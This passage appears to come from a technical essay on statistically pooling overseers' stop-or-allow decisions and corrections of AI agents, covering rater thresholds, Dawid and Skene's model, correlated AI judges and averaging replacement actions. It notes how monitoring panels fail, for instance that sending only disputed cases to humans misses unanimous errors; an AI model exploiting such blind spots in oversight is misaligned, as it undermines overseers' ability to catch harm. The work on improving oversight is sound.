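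The best evidence on replay comes from medical exams in which different groups of examiners see different students. *Determining the influence of different linking patterns* (Yeates, McCray and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed an exam taken by 113 students at 12 stations. Eight groups of examiners had no students in common, so the organisers filmed a few students and asked examiners to score four of the videos as well as their live students. About three-quarters of the examiners did so. The many-facet model then used the video scores to adjust every student's score for the group of examiners they had faced.

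Yeates and colleagues deleted videos from the data to see whether fewer would have been enough.

| Videos per examiner | Median correlation with the adjustments from four videos | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.87–0.97 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.65–0.94 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.36–0.91 |

These correlations are inflated because the smaller sets are part of the set of four. When the researchers compared pairs of videos that did not overlap, the adjustments correlated at only 0.41 to 0.62. A developer who linked overseers with two recordings could therefore get quite different adjustments by choosing another two. The researchers also had only eight groups of examiners to adjust for, so the correlations are less certain than one might expect from a study of 113 students.

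Reducing the share of examiners who scored videos did less harm. The median correlation was still 0.95 when that share fell from 76% to 60%. At 50%, the median was 0.78, and one random selection of examiners gave a correlation of 0.29.

Examiners who scored the same students live and on video showed no systematic difference between the two sets of scores. This is encouraging, but medical examiners only observe and score. An overseer who stops a live agent has to act in time, and may have to finish the job or explain the delay. The effort of stepping in raises the measured threshold, and it is close to zero when watching a recording. If this effort is the same for everyone, replay lowers all the thresholds equally and preserves the gaps between them. If Cara looks lenient on live shifts mainly because her stop button is awkward, replay will make her look stricter and the gap will shrink.

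A developer can test whether overseers judge recordings differently from live cases by replaying some of each overseer's own live cases to them weeks later, up to the point where they intervened or let the action pass. If their judgments shift by different amounts, the thresholds measured from recordings do not describe their live work.

### Comparing two actions judged by the same overseer

A developer who only wants to know which actions are worse may not need to measure thresholds at all. Suppose one overseer with threshold t judges actions A and B. The chance of stopping A and allowing B is

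exp(bA − t) / [(1 + exp(bA − t)) (1 + exp(bB − t))]

The chance of stopping B and allowing A has exp(bB − t) on top and the same denominator. If the overseer stops exactly one of the two, the chance that it was A is therefore

exp(bA) / (exp(bA) + exp(bB))

The threshold has cancelled. For actions X and Y, with a badness of 1 and 0, this gives 73%, whoever the overseer is.

| | Stops only X | Stops only Y | Share of one-sided stops that are of X |
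|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (t = −1) | 24% | 9% | 73% |
| Ben (t = 0) | 37% | 13% | 73% |
| Cara (t = 2) | 24% | 9% | 73% |

Ben provides more usable pairs because his threshold lies closer to the two actions, but all three overseers favour the same answer to the same degree. A developer can therefore pool these comparisons without knowing which overseers are strict.

This method could not have worked on the original log, which contains no pairs to compare because Ana saw only Y and Cara saw only X. But it would have given no answer rather than a wrong one. It also can't compare the day and night shifts unless somebody works both.

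The overseer's threshold must also stay the same between the two decisions. Suppose Ben judges Y in the morning and X in the afternoon, and his threshold rises by 1 unit in between. The rise cancels out the extra badness of X, so he is as likely to stop only Y as only X. Presenting the actions in random order prevents drift in his threshold from favouring either one on average, but the drift will still make the difference between them look smaller.

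### What preference comparisons solve

Asking an overseer directly which of two actions is worse also removes the effect of the threshold. Every pair is usable, because an overseer who would stop both actions, or neither, can still say which is worse. The psychologist Louis Thurstone developed a way to build a scale from such comparisons in the 1920s. Moses groups Thurstone's method with Rasch's because both aim for comparisons that don't depend on who supplied the data.

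Preferences rank actions but don't show how bad an action must be before an overseer should stop the agent. A developer who learns that X is worse than Y still doesn't know whether either is acceptable.

Differences in skill cause a further problem. If an overseer has slope a, the chance of choosing A as the worse action becomes

1 / (1 + exp(−a(bA − bB)))

The threshold is still absent, but the answer now depends on the overseer's slope. An overseer with a slope of 1 picks X over Y 73% of the time, and one with a slope of 3 picks it 95% of the time.

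Suppose a developer compares two actions, P and Q, with the same reference action. P is 0.5 units worse than the reference, and overseers with a slope of 3 judge it worse 82% of the time. Q is 1 unit worse, but overseers with a slope of 1 judge it worse only 73% of the time. If the developer pools the comparisons, they will conclude that P is worse than Q. This happens because different people judged different cases, as in the example of Ana and Cara.

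Unequal slopes also make it unclear who is stricter, since the more skilled of two overseers with the same threshold stops more of the actions above it and fewer of those below it. The Council of Europe chapter notes that models with unequal slopes lose the property that lets raters and examinees be compared independently of each other. If an analyst doubles every badness and threshold and halves every slope, the predictions don't change, so the unit of the scale is now as arbitrary as its zero. To align two teams whose slopes may differ, an analyst needs anchors at two or more levels of badness, because one anchor can fix the zero but not the unit.

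### How many decisions it takes to measure a threshold

Even with perfect anchors, rare interventions make a threshold hard to measure. If the badness of each case is known and the slope is 1, the standard error of a threshold estimated from n independent decisions is about

1 / √(n p(1 − p))

where p is the chance of a stop. The product p(1 − p) is largest at 50%, where each decision is hardest to predict and so reveals the most.

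| Intervention rate | Standard error from 100 cases | Cases needed for a standard error of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.20 | 100 |
| 20% | 0.25 | 156 |
| 10% | 0.33 | 278 |
| 5% | 0.46 | 526 |
| 1% | 1.01 | 2,525 |

In the TestDaF sitting with 18 raters, the severity estimate for one of the strictest raters had a standard error of 0.20. That rater gave graded marks on several criteria, which carry more information than a single decision to stop or allow.

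Comparing two overseers takes more data than measuring one, because both estimates contain errors. With 100 cases each, the standard error of the gap between them is 0.28 at a 50% intervention rate and 0.65 at 5%, so 100 cases each are enough to detect the 3-unit gap between Ana and Cara at either rate. A developer who wants an 80% chance of detecting a half-unit gap at the usual 5% significance level needs about 250 cases per overseer at a 50% intervention rate and about 1,300 at 5%.

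These figures are best cases. An overseer with a slope of 0.5 has twice the standard error at the same intervention rate, and uncertainty about how bad the cases are increases the error further.

For an overseer who stops only 5% of live actions, a hundred well-chosen recordings can be more informative than several hundred live decisions. The best recordings show actions that the overseer would stop about half the time. A developer can find them by starting with a wide range of cases, then showing a milder case after each stop and a worse one after each pass.

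## Methods for pooling corrections

The simplest way to combine several overseers' decisions about the same action is to count votes. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara have thresholds of −1, 0 and 2, and each independently decides whether to intervene on the milder action Y and the worse action X.

| The panel stops an action if | Y (b = 0) | X (b = 1) | Badness at which the panel stops half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
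| any one overseer stops it | 88% | 98% | −1.5 |
| a majority stops it | 43% | 73% | 0.2 |
| all three stop it | 4% | 17% | 2.3 |

The chance that all three let Y pass is 0.27 × 0.5 × 0.88, or 12%, so at least one stops it 88% of the time. All three rules rank X above Y, but they differ greatly in strictness. The panel is stricter than Ana if one vote to stop is enough, close to Ben if it needs a majority, and more lenient than Cara if the vote must be unanimous.

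If one vote is enough, adding overseers also makes the panel stricter, even if nobody's threshold changes. Ten people as lenient as Cara will stop Y 72% of the time, about as often as Ana does alone.

Voting helps only when several people see the same action. In the original log, only one person watches each action, so every voting rule returns that person's decision, and the developer again gets 73% for Y and 27% for X.

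### Adjusting for thresholds

If the developer has used shared cases to measure the thresholds, the original log becomes usable. With a slope of 1, the threshold formula rearranges to

badness = log-odds of a stop + threshold

Ana's 73% gives log-odds of 1, and adding Ana's threshold of −1 gives the true value of Y, which is 0. Cara's 27% gives log-odds of −1, and adding Cara's threshold of 2 gives the true value of X, which is 1.

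The developer can then train the agent as if one person had watched everything. An overseer with a threshold of 0 would stop Y 50% of the time and X 73% of the time. With a penalty of −1 for each stop, the agent receives an average of −0.50 for Y and −0.73 for X, so it learns to prefer Y, whereas it learned to prefer X from the raw log.

Any error in the estimated thresholds carries over to the estimates for the actions. If Ana and Cara each judged 100 shared cases and stopped about 5% of them, the gap between their thresholds has a standard error of 0.65. The estimated difference between X and Y is then at least as uncertain, and X will be estimated as the milder action about 6% of the time.

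The adjustment also assumes that Cara applies her usual threshold to actions like X. If she is 1 unit more lenient than usual about overwritten notes, the true badness of X is 2, and the adjusted figure is too low.

### Standardising each overseer's scores

Analysts often use a simpler adjustment for graded marks. They subtract each rater's average from that rater's marks and divide by the rater's standard deviation. The result, called a z-score, measures how far a mark is above or below what that rater usually gives.

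Both steps can be necessary. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic ratings on a scale from 1 to 5, raters' average marks ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of their marks that were either 1 or 5 ranged from 10% to 81%. Subtracting each rater's average removes the first difference, and dividing by the rater's standard deviation reduces the second.

Z-scores need no shared cases, but they assume that all raters saw an equally good and equally varied set of cases. *ELQA* (2022), which evaluated answers to questions about English, came close to meeting this assumption. Its raters saw five answers to each question, one from each source under comparison, so no rater could get answers from only the better sources.

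The assumption is false in the log of Ana and Cara. Each person saw only one kind of action, so after standardising, Ana's marks for Y and Cara's marks for X would both average 0, and the two actions would appear equally bad. If one overseer watches a careful agent and another watches a careless one, standardising also removes the difference between the agents' average marks.

Converting stop-or-allow decisions to z-scores also gives an overseer's stops more weight the rarer they are. For an overseer who stops half of all actions, a stop becomes +1 and an allow becomes −1. For one who stops 10%, a stop becomes +3 and an allow becomes −0.33. The extra weight makes sense if the overseer rarely stops actions because they are lenient, but not if they were watching a well-behaved agent. An overseer who never stops anything has a standard deviation of 0, so their z-scores are undefined.

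*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), which studied ratings of machine translations, only "weakly" recommends z-scores. A weak recommendation seems right for overseers too, because z-scores are reasonable when a developer assigns cases at random but risky when overseers work different shifts.

### Dawid and Skene's error-rate model

Another approach treats each action as either harmful or harmless and estimates how often each overseer misjudges it. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate observers' error rates when nobody knows the right answers. They developed the method with medical records in mind, and it has since become a standard way to combine labels for machine learning. Applied to overseers, it has four steps.

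1. The analyst guesses how likely each action is to be harmful, for instance from the share of overseers who stopped it.
2. Using these guesses, the analyst estimates what share of all actions are harmful, and how often each overseer stops harmful and harmless ones. An action with a 70% chance of being harmful counts as 0.7 of a harmful action and 0.3 of a harmless one.
3. The analyst uses those rates to recalculate each action's chance of being harmful.
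4. The analyst repeats steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

Step 3 works as follows. Suppose 10% of actions are harmful. Ana stops 89% of harmful actions and 23% of harmless ones, Ben 77% and 11%, and Cara 60% and 4%. If Ana and Ben stop an action and Cara allows it, the two possibilities have these weights:

harmful: 0.1 × 0.89 × 0.77 × 0.40 = 0.027

harmless: 0.9 × 0.23 × 0.11 × 0.96 = 0.022

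The probability that the action is harmful is 0.027 / (0.027 + 0.022), or about 56%. If Cara also stops it, the probability rises to 98%.

Because each overseer has two error rates, the model can separate strictness from skill and weight each person's stops appropriately. An action has a 30% chance of being harmful if only Ana is watching and she stops it, compared with 63% if only Cara is watching and she stops it.

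Paun, Carpenter and colleagues compared majority voting with six statistical models on four sets of language labels in *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation* (2018). In a set where people judged whether one sentence followed from another, majority voting was right about 90% of items and Dawid and Skene's model about 92%. In a set from an online game, where players varied much more in ability, the figures were 88% and 94%. On two smaller sets, there was practically no difference. The model therefore seems most useful when raters differ a lot. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) similarly recommends the model for three or more raters whose kappa is below 0.6.

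The method can go wrong when records are short. If an overseer has never stopped an action that looks harmless, their estimated false-alarm rate may be exactly 0. The method then treats any action that person later stops as certainly harmful, even if everyone else allows it. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, note such extreme estimates in the original paper, which analysed anaesthetists' assessments of 45 patients.

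Their own software avoids this by starting with a weak assumption about each rater, equivalent to about eight earlier judgements, 60% of them correct. An overseer who raised no false alarms on 20 harmless actions would then have an estimated false-alarm rate of about 11%.

The data also fit equally well if "harmful" and "harmless" are swapped and every overseer is usually wrong. Assuming that most overseers do better than chance normally resolves this ambiguity. Paun and colleagues instead used about five items of each class with known answers to determine which label was which.

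The model's most serious limitation for overseers may be that it has only two kinds of action, so it assumes that an overseer is equally likely to stop every harmful action, whether barely harmful or catastrophic. Suppose half of the harmful actions have a badness of 0 and half have a badness of 4, and two people with Ben's threshold watch them. Each person stops 74% of the harmful actions. If their decisions were independent, they would both stop the same harmful action 55% of the time, but they do so 61% of the time because they agree on the obvious cases. The model counts this extra agreement as extra evidence, so its probabilities tend to be too close to 0% or 100%.

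The data also set the boundary between the two classes, and the developer might have drawn it elsewhere. The threshold formula suits actions that vary by degree, while Dawid and Skene's model suits questions with a definite answer, such as whether a command deleted a file.

### When overseers make the same mistakes

Dawid and Skene's model assumes that overseers make their errors independently. AI overseers are especially likely to violate this assumption, because many of them learned from similar data.

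Suppose an AI overseer stops 80% of harmful actions and 20% of harmless ones, and 10% of actions are harmful. If the overseer stops an action, the chance that the action is harmful is 31%. If three independent overseers of this kind all stop it, the chance is 88%. But if the second and third are copies that always decide as the first does, the chance is still 31%, and a developer who assumes the three are independent will overestimate it as 88%.

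*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) shows that assuming independence can cause worse errors than overconfidence. In one example with only three judges, a method that assumes independence assigns a probability close to 1 to the wrong answer, even though it uses the correct error rates for each judge.

They also prove that adding judges does not necessarily help. In some settings, every judge is better than chance overall, but sometimes all of them tend toward the wrong answer. A method that assumes the judges are independent treats this as decisive evidence, so it keeps making a fixed share of errors however many judges the developer adds. A method that models the dependence makes almost no errors once there are enough judges.

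One proposed method adds a term for each pair of judges that tend to vote alike. It did better than the classical methods on tests of relevance, toxicity and summaries with six AI judges. But estimating the extra terms requires data, and the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of judges.

Unanimous agreement among overseers does not guarantee that they are right. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) notes that a common measure of disagreement is zero whether a panel is unanimously right or unanimously wrong. A developer who sends only disputed cases to a human will therefore miss every case the panel gets unanimously wrong.

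### Weighting by skill

If errors are independent, the best way to combine yes-or-no votes is a weighted sum. Balasubramanian and colleagues give each overseer's weight as the log-odds of stopping a harmful action minus the log-odds of stopping a harmless one. For the four overseers who each watched 1,000 actions, the weights are 3.3 each for Ana and Ben, 3.6 for Cara and 1.6 for Dan.

Ana, Ben and Cara have similar weights despite their different thresholds, because they are equally skilled. Dan is less skilled, so his vote counts about half as much. The overseers' thresholds mainly affect how many votes the panel should require. In the threshold formula, the slope serves as the weight, so an overseer with a slope of 3 counts three times as much as one with a slope of 1.

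Allowing for differences in raters' consistency can make estimates noticeably more accurate when some raters are careless. Uto and Ueno, in *A generalized many-facet Rasch model and its Bayesian estimation*, simulated ten raters who marked 30 people on five tasks, then replaced half the marks from six of the raters with random ones. A model that allowed raters to differ in consistency estimated people's ability with a typical error of 0.18 standard deviations, compared with 0.26 for a model that gave every rater the same consistency. When only two raters were careless, the errors were much closer, at 0.13 and 0.15.

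If the analyst has to estimate skill from agreement among the overseers, the model will give less weight to a specialist who recognises a danger that nine others miss, because it will count the specialist's correct stops as false alarms.

### Short records and partial pooling

A new overseer may have judged too few cases for a reliable threshold. The analyst could use the overseer's own estimate anyway, or assume that the overseer is average. Partial pooling is a compromise, which analysts usually implement with a hierarchical model. The model treats the overseers' thresholds as draws from one bell-shaped distribution and gives each person's own data the weight

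group spread² / (group spread² + standard error²)

If an overseer stopped 5% of 100 known cases, the estimate of their threshold has a standard error of about 0.46. If thresholds in the group have a standard deviation of 0.5, the weight on the overseer's own estimate is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.21), or 0.54. If that estimate is 2 and the group average is 0, the partially pooled estimate is about 1.1. After 526 cases, the standard error is 0.2, the weight is 0.86, and the pooled estimate rises to 1.7. Partial pooling also gives a finite threshold to an overseer who has never intervened, although that threshold comes mostly from the group.

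Partial pooling reduces the average error across overseers, but it can do harm when an overseer really is unusual. Suppose the analyst applies the weight of 0.54 to both Ana and Cara. Ana's threshold shrinks from −1 to −0.54, and Cara's from 2 to 1.08. The adjusted badness is then 0.46 for Y and 0.08 for X, so Y looks worse again. X looks worse only if the gap between the two thresholds exceeds 2, and shrinkage has reduced that gap from 3 to about 1.6.

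The cause is a group spread of 0.5, which is too small for a group that contains both Ana and Cara. With a spread of 1.5, the weight is 0.91 and the actions are in the right order. A developer with only three or four overseers can't estimate the spread well, so it is worth checking whether the order changes under other plausible values.

Paun and colleagues found that partial pooling helped on one real dataset and hurt on another. On a set of only 177 items, the partially pooled version of Dawid and Skene's model predicted unseen labels better than the original, which had fitted the noise. But on the labels from the online game, it labeled 89% of items correctly, compared with 94% for the original. The game had a handful of excellent players and many poor ones, and a single bell curve pulled the estimates for the two groups toward each other. A company that pools corrections from trained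 safety staff and casual users should expect the same problem and estimate a separate average for each group.

### Independent experts or interchangeable instruments

All these methods rest on an assumption about what a second opinion adds. Linacre's *The Hierarchical Rater Model from a Rasch Perspective* describes two views. In the first, raters are independent experts with different perspectives on the work, so every extra rating is new evidence about the person who did it. In the second, raters are interchangeable scoring machines that should all give the same mark, so an extra rating only helps to check that mark. The many-facet Rasch model fits the first view, while Dawid and Skene's model is closer to the second.

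An analyst who treats several ratings of the same run as independent evidence about an agent will be overconfident. Suppose a developer wants to know how bad an agent's behaviour usually is. The behaviour varies from run to run with a variance of 1, and raters' marks vary around the right mark for a run with a variance of 1. A single rating then has an error variance of 2 as a measure of the agent. If four people rate the same run, the error variance of their average is 1 + 1/4, or 1.25, because averaging reduces the variation between raters but not the variation between runs. Treating the four ratings as independent would give 2/4, or 0.5.

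This also affects how to allocate a fixed number of ratings. With 100 ratings, having four people rate each of 25 runs gives an error variance of 0.05, while having one person rate each of 100 runs gives 0.02. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* accordingly recommends one rating per item. A developer who also needs to measure overseers' thresholds should still have every overseer judge a small common set.

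Whether overseers are viewed as interchangeable instruments or as independent experts, more ratings of a particular action help answer a question about it, such as whether X is worse than Y. Under the first view, though, the overseers are all estimating the same right answer, whereas under the second they may have good reasons to disagree.

Linacre notes that real rating schemes ask raters both to use their expertise and to conform. The hierarchical rater model is meant to accommodate this by first modeling the ideal mark for each piece of work, then how each rater departs from it. Linacre objects that the version he discusses treats marks as evenly spaced measurements and mishandles the ends of the scale, which makes lenient raters look even more lenient. Uto and Ueno add that the model needs a lot of data because it has to estimate an ideal mark for every piece of work.

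### Testing adjustment on OpenAI's summary ratings

The reanalysis by Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish shows what adjustment can change in practice. The summaries came from 19 sources, including AI systems, human writers and a rule that copied an article's first three sentences. For the 371 summaries that two or more people had rated, weighted kappa ranged from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for factual accuracy. These values are low partly because so many marks were sevens. On accuracy, for instance, raters gave identical marks 68.5% of the time.

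Adjusting for who did the rating accounts for only part of the change in ranking. By raw average, T5 was the best AI system, followed by a system trained on human-written news summaries and then one trained on human feedback. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish first fitted a model that replaced the averages with estimates of quality but had no terms for raters, and this moved the human-feedback system into second place. When they added terms for the raters, that system and a smaller one trained on human feedback rose above all the others, including the human writers.

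The rest is hard to interpret because the researchers had to fit each source separately, and separate models may not share a zero point. Suppose Ana and Ben rate one system, Ben and Cara rate another, and each fit sets the average threshold of its own raters to zero. If the true averages are −0.5 and 1, the first system will look 1.5 units worse than it should compared with the second. The adjustment would remove the differences within each panel but leave the difference between panels, which distorts the ranking.

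This may not have happened here, because mostly the same people probably marked every source. If they did, a harsh rater lowered all the scores, and adjusting for that harshness should hardly change their order. Something else must explain most of the reordering, perhaps the way individual raters used the scale or noise in the smaller samples.

Some raters may also have been harsher toward certain systems, since the estimates for the same rater varied between systems. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish point out that Rater 10, who was severe and favoured the middle of the scale, had rated the winning system. If Rater 10 was equally severe with every system, this should not have disadvantaged the winner in particular. But if Rater 10 was harsher on this one, the reason may have been a real fault in its summaries, in which case the adjustment would have removed a valid objection.

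A simpler check would compare only the scores that the same rater gave to summaries of the same article. The rater's strictness would then affect both summaries equally, and different raters' scales wouldn't need a common zero point. If the human-feedback systems also scored higher in those comparisons, the new ranking would be much more convincing. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call their analysis a proof of concept.

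Their paper also gives conflicting instructions for spotting raters who avoid extreme marks. One passage links this habit to closely spaced step heights, and another links it to widely spaced ones. The second is right because, as Uto and Ueno also describe, a wider gap between two steps makes the mark between them more common. On a three-point scale, a rater gives the middle mark to work at the centre of the scale 58% of the time with steps at −1 and 1, and 79% of the time with steps at −2 and 2. The mistake doesn't affect the published ranking, but an analyst who followed the first passage would flag the wrong raters.

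### Pooling replacement actions

Replacement actions need their own pooling method because averaging them can fail. If one overseer turns the wheel 30 degrees left to avoid an obstacle and another turns it 30 degrees right, the average correction is to drive straight into the obstacle.

Training a system to minimise its squared distance from the corrections, a common objective, produces this average even if nobody intends it. Driving straight ahead has a penalty of 30² + 30², or 1,800, while turning 30 degrees either way has a penalty of 60², or 3,600. The crash therefore has half the penalty of either safe choice.

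Weighting the overseers does not solve the problem unless one of them gets nearly all the weight. If two people steer a car left by 25 and 35 degrees to avoid an obstacle and a third steers right by 30, the average is 10 degrees left, and the car may still hit the obstacle. It is safer to group the corrections by manoeuvre, choose one group, and average only within it. In this example, choosing the left group gives 30 degrees left. The system must also keep to its choice, because if it chooses again at every moment, the car may still end up in the middle.

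Real corrections split this way. In Teegavarapu and colleagues' data, people and trained robots both succeeded about 70–80% of the time but often used different methods, such as grasping an object from the left or the right. The people could not see the robot's overall plan, so some of their corrections pushed it toward a different solution from the one it was learning.

### Learning each teacher's habits

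Averaging makes more sense when overseers agree on the manoeuvre and differ only in how they carry it out. Some people habitually turn the wheel too far, and others react late. *MIND MELD* (Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and colleagues, 2022) introduced a way to learn such habits and correct for them.

Participants watched a simulated car drive and turned a steering wheel to show what it should have done. They started with 16 recorded drives, the first four of which were practice. The researchers had calculated the best steering at every moment of these drives. A neural network learned to predict the difference between the best steering at a given moment and each person's correction. Its inputs were the person's steering just before and after that moment and an embedding, a short list of numbers that summarised the person's style.

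The researchers trained the network on 76 people and then held it fixed. Another 42 people completed the recorded drives, which the researchers used only to find each person's embedding. They then taught a car to reach a target. The network adjusted each correction for the person's habits before the car learned from it.

For the new participants, the adjustment improved the corrections on the recorded drives by 37.6%. Over the whole study, cars that learned from adjusted corrections reached the target 2.1 times as often as cars that learned from the raw ones. The advantage was greater for people whose timing was poor. Participants also found the cars that learned from adjusted corrections less work to teach, although their task was the same with both.

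The method has demanding assumptions. A person's habits must stay the same across tasks and over time, and the developer needs practice tasks with known answers. An earlier paper on the method, *Improving Robot-Centric Learning from Demonstration via Personalized Embeddings* (2021), acknowledges that it also assumes a single best solution. If the reference answer is to pass an obstacle on the left, the network will treat a safe pass on the right as a bad habit. Each participant taught their own car, so the study doesn't show how well corrections from several people would work together after adjustment. Pooling adjusted corrections should be safer than pooling raw ones as long as everyone has the same manoeuvre in mind.

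Later work has relaxed the need for known answers. In *Reciprocal MIND MELD*, Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and Gombolay (2023) trained a network to predict a teacher's errors without known answers and used the predictions to coach the teacher. People's demonstrations clearly improved, but the evidence that robots then learned new tasks better was weaker (p = 0.045).

*Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025) fits a simple policy to the overall trend in a person's demonstrations and lets the robot depart from individual actions that don't follow that trend. It needs no extra labels. In one test, a robot arm learned to hit a puck every time, although the person teaching it had sometimes missed. This works if all the demonstrations are attempts at the same behaviour. If several teachers have different aims, a single simple policy might match none of those aims.

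Teegavarapu and colleagues' method, Q-OIL, gives the robot a small bonus for actions that a person took during a takeover, in addition to the reward for completing the task. The bonus encourages the robot to try what people did, without anyone deciding in advance which correction is right. It matters less as takeovers become rare. The method keeps a separate estimate of the task reward alone, so that the bonus doesn't also reward the mistakes that led to the takeover.

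Q-OIL succeeded more often on two tasks for a two-armed robot than a method that combined copying corrections with learning from the task reward. Q-OIL put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in 50% of 30 trials, while the other method never did. It poured coffee beans from a test tube into a beaker in 70% of ten trials, compared with 30% for the other method.

This approach looks promising for pooling. If one person grasps from the left and another from the right, the robot can try both and keep whichever succeeds more often. But in the simulator study with four participants, each robot had a single supervisor, so nobody has yet shown that the approach works with mixed corrections. The approach also requires a measure of success that doesn't depend on the overseers. Such a measure exists for putting a bottle in a pocket, but not for deciding whether an agent should have reworded a colleague's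 sentence.

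## When a different threshold is a legitimate standard

A developer who has measured how strict Ana and Cara are can remove the difference from the record. Whether the developer should do so is a separate question. The argument for removing it has three premises:

1. Overseers judge the same quality.
2. Where each overseer draws the line is no evidence about which actions people ought to stop.
3. One standard should apply to everyone.

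If all three premises are true, a difference in thresholds is only a measurement error, so the developer should estimate the thresholds and remove the differences. The premises are plausible for exams, because examiners mark the same skills and no candidate should fail because a strict examiner happened to mark their paper. The premises are less plausible for AI oversight.

### Overseers may be judging different things

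*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) provides strong evidence against a shared quality. In the study, three psychiatrists marked 360 replies by language models to invented messages about mental health. After practising with the scale together for 90 minutes, they marked each reply from 1 to 5 on eight criteria. Psychiatrist A's marks averaged 4.19 and psychiatrist C's 3.64, so C looks like a strict overseer whose marks need raising by about half a point.

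Much of that gap came from a disagreement about what a good reply contains. A's average score for how well a reply made its limits clear was 1.69 points above C's. C gave 92% of replies a 2 for this, because C wanted an explicit reminder that the writer was an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. The average of their marks is about 3, which matches neither standard.

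In interviews, A's first concern was whether a reply could hurt someone. Psychiatrist B worried that a safe but cold reply would make a person close the chat and not try again. B could therefore mark down a cautious reply that A would accept, and adjusting for how strict each is overall would not reconcile their ratings.

C's marks for harm are harder to interpret. Jafari and colleagues describe 5 as the best mark on every criterion, but later treat a high harm score as meaning more harm. C gave the highest harm scores, averaging above 4.7. If 5 was the best mark, C found the replies less harmful than the other two raters did but also less adequate, which a single threshold can't represent.

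The best reply to this objection is that overseers may agree about a narrower quality. A and C would probably agree on which replies contain an explicit reminder, and disagree only about whether a reply needs one. If the developer decides whether replies need one, any remaining difference on this criterion is more likely to be an error. Before adjusting anything, developers can also check whether overseers rank the same actions in the same order. Mishra and colleagues go further by not assuming a common scale, a choice they consider crucial when raters have different perspectives. Three psychiatrists are enough to prove that such disagreements exist among trained experts, but too few to measure how common they are.

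### Applying a rule or giving an opinion

Whether a different threshold is an error depends partly on what the developer asked overseers to do. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes prescriptive labelling, in which people apply a rule that somebody else has written, from descriptive labelling, in which they report their own view.

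They tested the difference by giving 200 Twitter posts to three groups of 20 people.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether you personally find the post hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply detailed guidelines on hate speech | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Detailed guidelines made people agree much more closely, but a short definition produced no more agreement than asking for their opinions. An instruction such as "stop the agent if it does anything unacceptable" resembles the short definition. Although it is worded as a rule, each overseer has to decide what is unacceptable.

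If Ana and Cara are applying the same written rule but have different thresholds, at least one of them is misapplying it. The developer can check both against anchor cases that the rule's authors have decided, and adjust their records accordingly. If the developer instead asked for their own views, their thresholds are part of those views. The developer may still correct for an awkward stop button or for periods when nobody was watching, but removing the rest of the difference would delete the views it asked for.

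People can consistently apply a bad rule, so high agreement doesn't make a rule right. Guidelines also don't eliminate personal standards. *Just a strange pic* (2025) found that people judging the safety of AI-generated images drew on social experience that the labelling framework didn't cover.

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes disagreements caused by misunderstood tasks, ambiguous rules and real differences in values. Misunderstandings call for better training, ambiguous rules for clearer ones, and differences in values for deliberation about whose view to follow.

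To look for these causes, they used 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had each rated for safety. For each person, they trained a simple model to predict "unsafe" labels from features of the conversation, such as a user asking for advice or a chatbot changing the subject. They then compared each model's rules with those of a model trained on experts' labels.

Some raters marked conversations unsafe because of what the user wrote, although they were instructed to judge only the chatbot. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject without challenging a harmful statement. The experts considered that safe, but the instructions were unclear on this point. Adjusting both groups' ratings for strictness would have hidden the first group's mistake, which training could fix, and an ambiguity that the people who wrote the instructions needed to resolve.

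The models show what people react to, but not always why. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguity and different values can be hard to separate, since clarifying a rule often means choosing between values. If a developer decides that changing the subject is acceptable, people who objected to it are wrong under the new rule, even though their reasons haven't changed.

### The nurse and the hobbyist

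Thresholds can also reflect what is at stake. Suppose a nurse and a hobbyist supervise the same medical assistant that recommends doses. The nurse considers a harmful dose 19 times as bad as an unnecessary interruption. The hobbyist, who is testing it on made-up patients, considers a harmful dose only 4 times as bad. By the cost rule, the nurse should stop any recommendation with more than a 5% chance of harm, and the hobbyist any with more than a 20% chance.

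In log-odds, those cut-offs are −2.9 and −1.4, which average to about a 10% chance of harm. An assistant trained to that average would give the nurse's patients a dose with an 8% chance of harm. It would also withhold a recommendation with a 15% chance of harm from the hobbyist, even though no patient is at risk. Averaging the thresholds discards useful information about where the assistant is working.

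A defender of adjustment can reply that strictness often has causes that are irrelevant to what the assistant should do. The nurse may fear blame or have trouble telling safe doses from dangerous ones. So the nurse's threshold is evidence that needs checking, and part of that is easy. The developer can have pharmacists review the doses that the nurse would stop and the hobbyist would allow. If only 1% of them would cause harm, the nurse is overestimating the danger. If 8% would, the nurse is right to stop them, provided that a harmful dose is 19 times as bad as an interruption, which intervention data can't settle.

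### When a minority bears the harm

A group may be stricter because it suffers the consequences. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises American school students about college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a government programme that helps low-income students pay for college.

Suppose information about the grant makes 80% of students one point worse off and the other 20% ten points better off. Including it helps the average student by 1.2 points, but leaving it out wins 80% of comparisons, so a chatbot trained on those comparisons will leave it out.

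The same can happen with interventions. If 80 overseers would allow a joke and the 20 people it targets would stop it, treating the 20 as too strict discards the objections of the people it affects. AI raters aren't a neutral reference either, because their strictness also varies with the group a comment targets. Sachdeva and Boudol therefore ask who sets the measurement scale.

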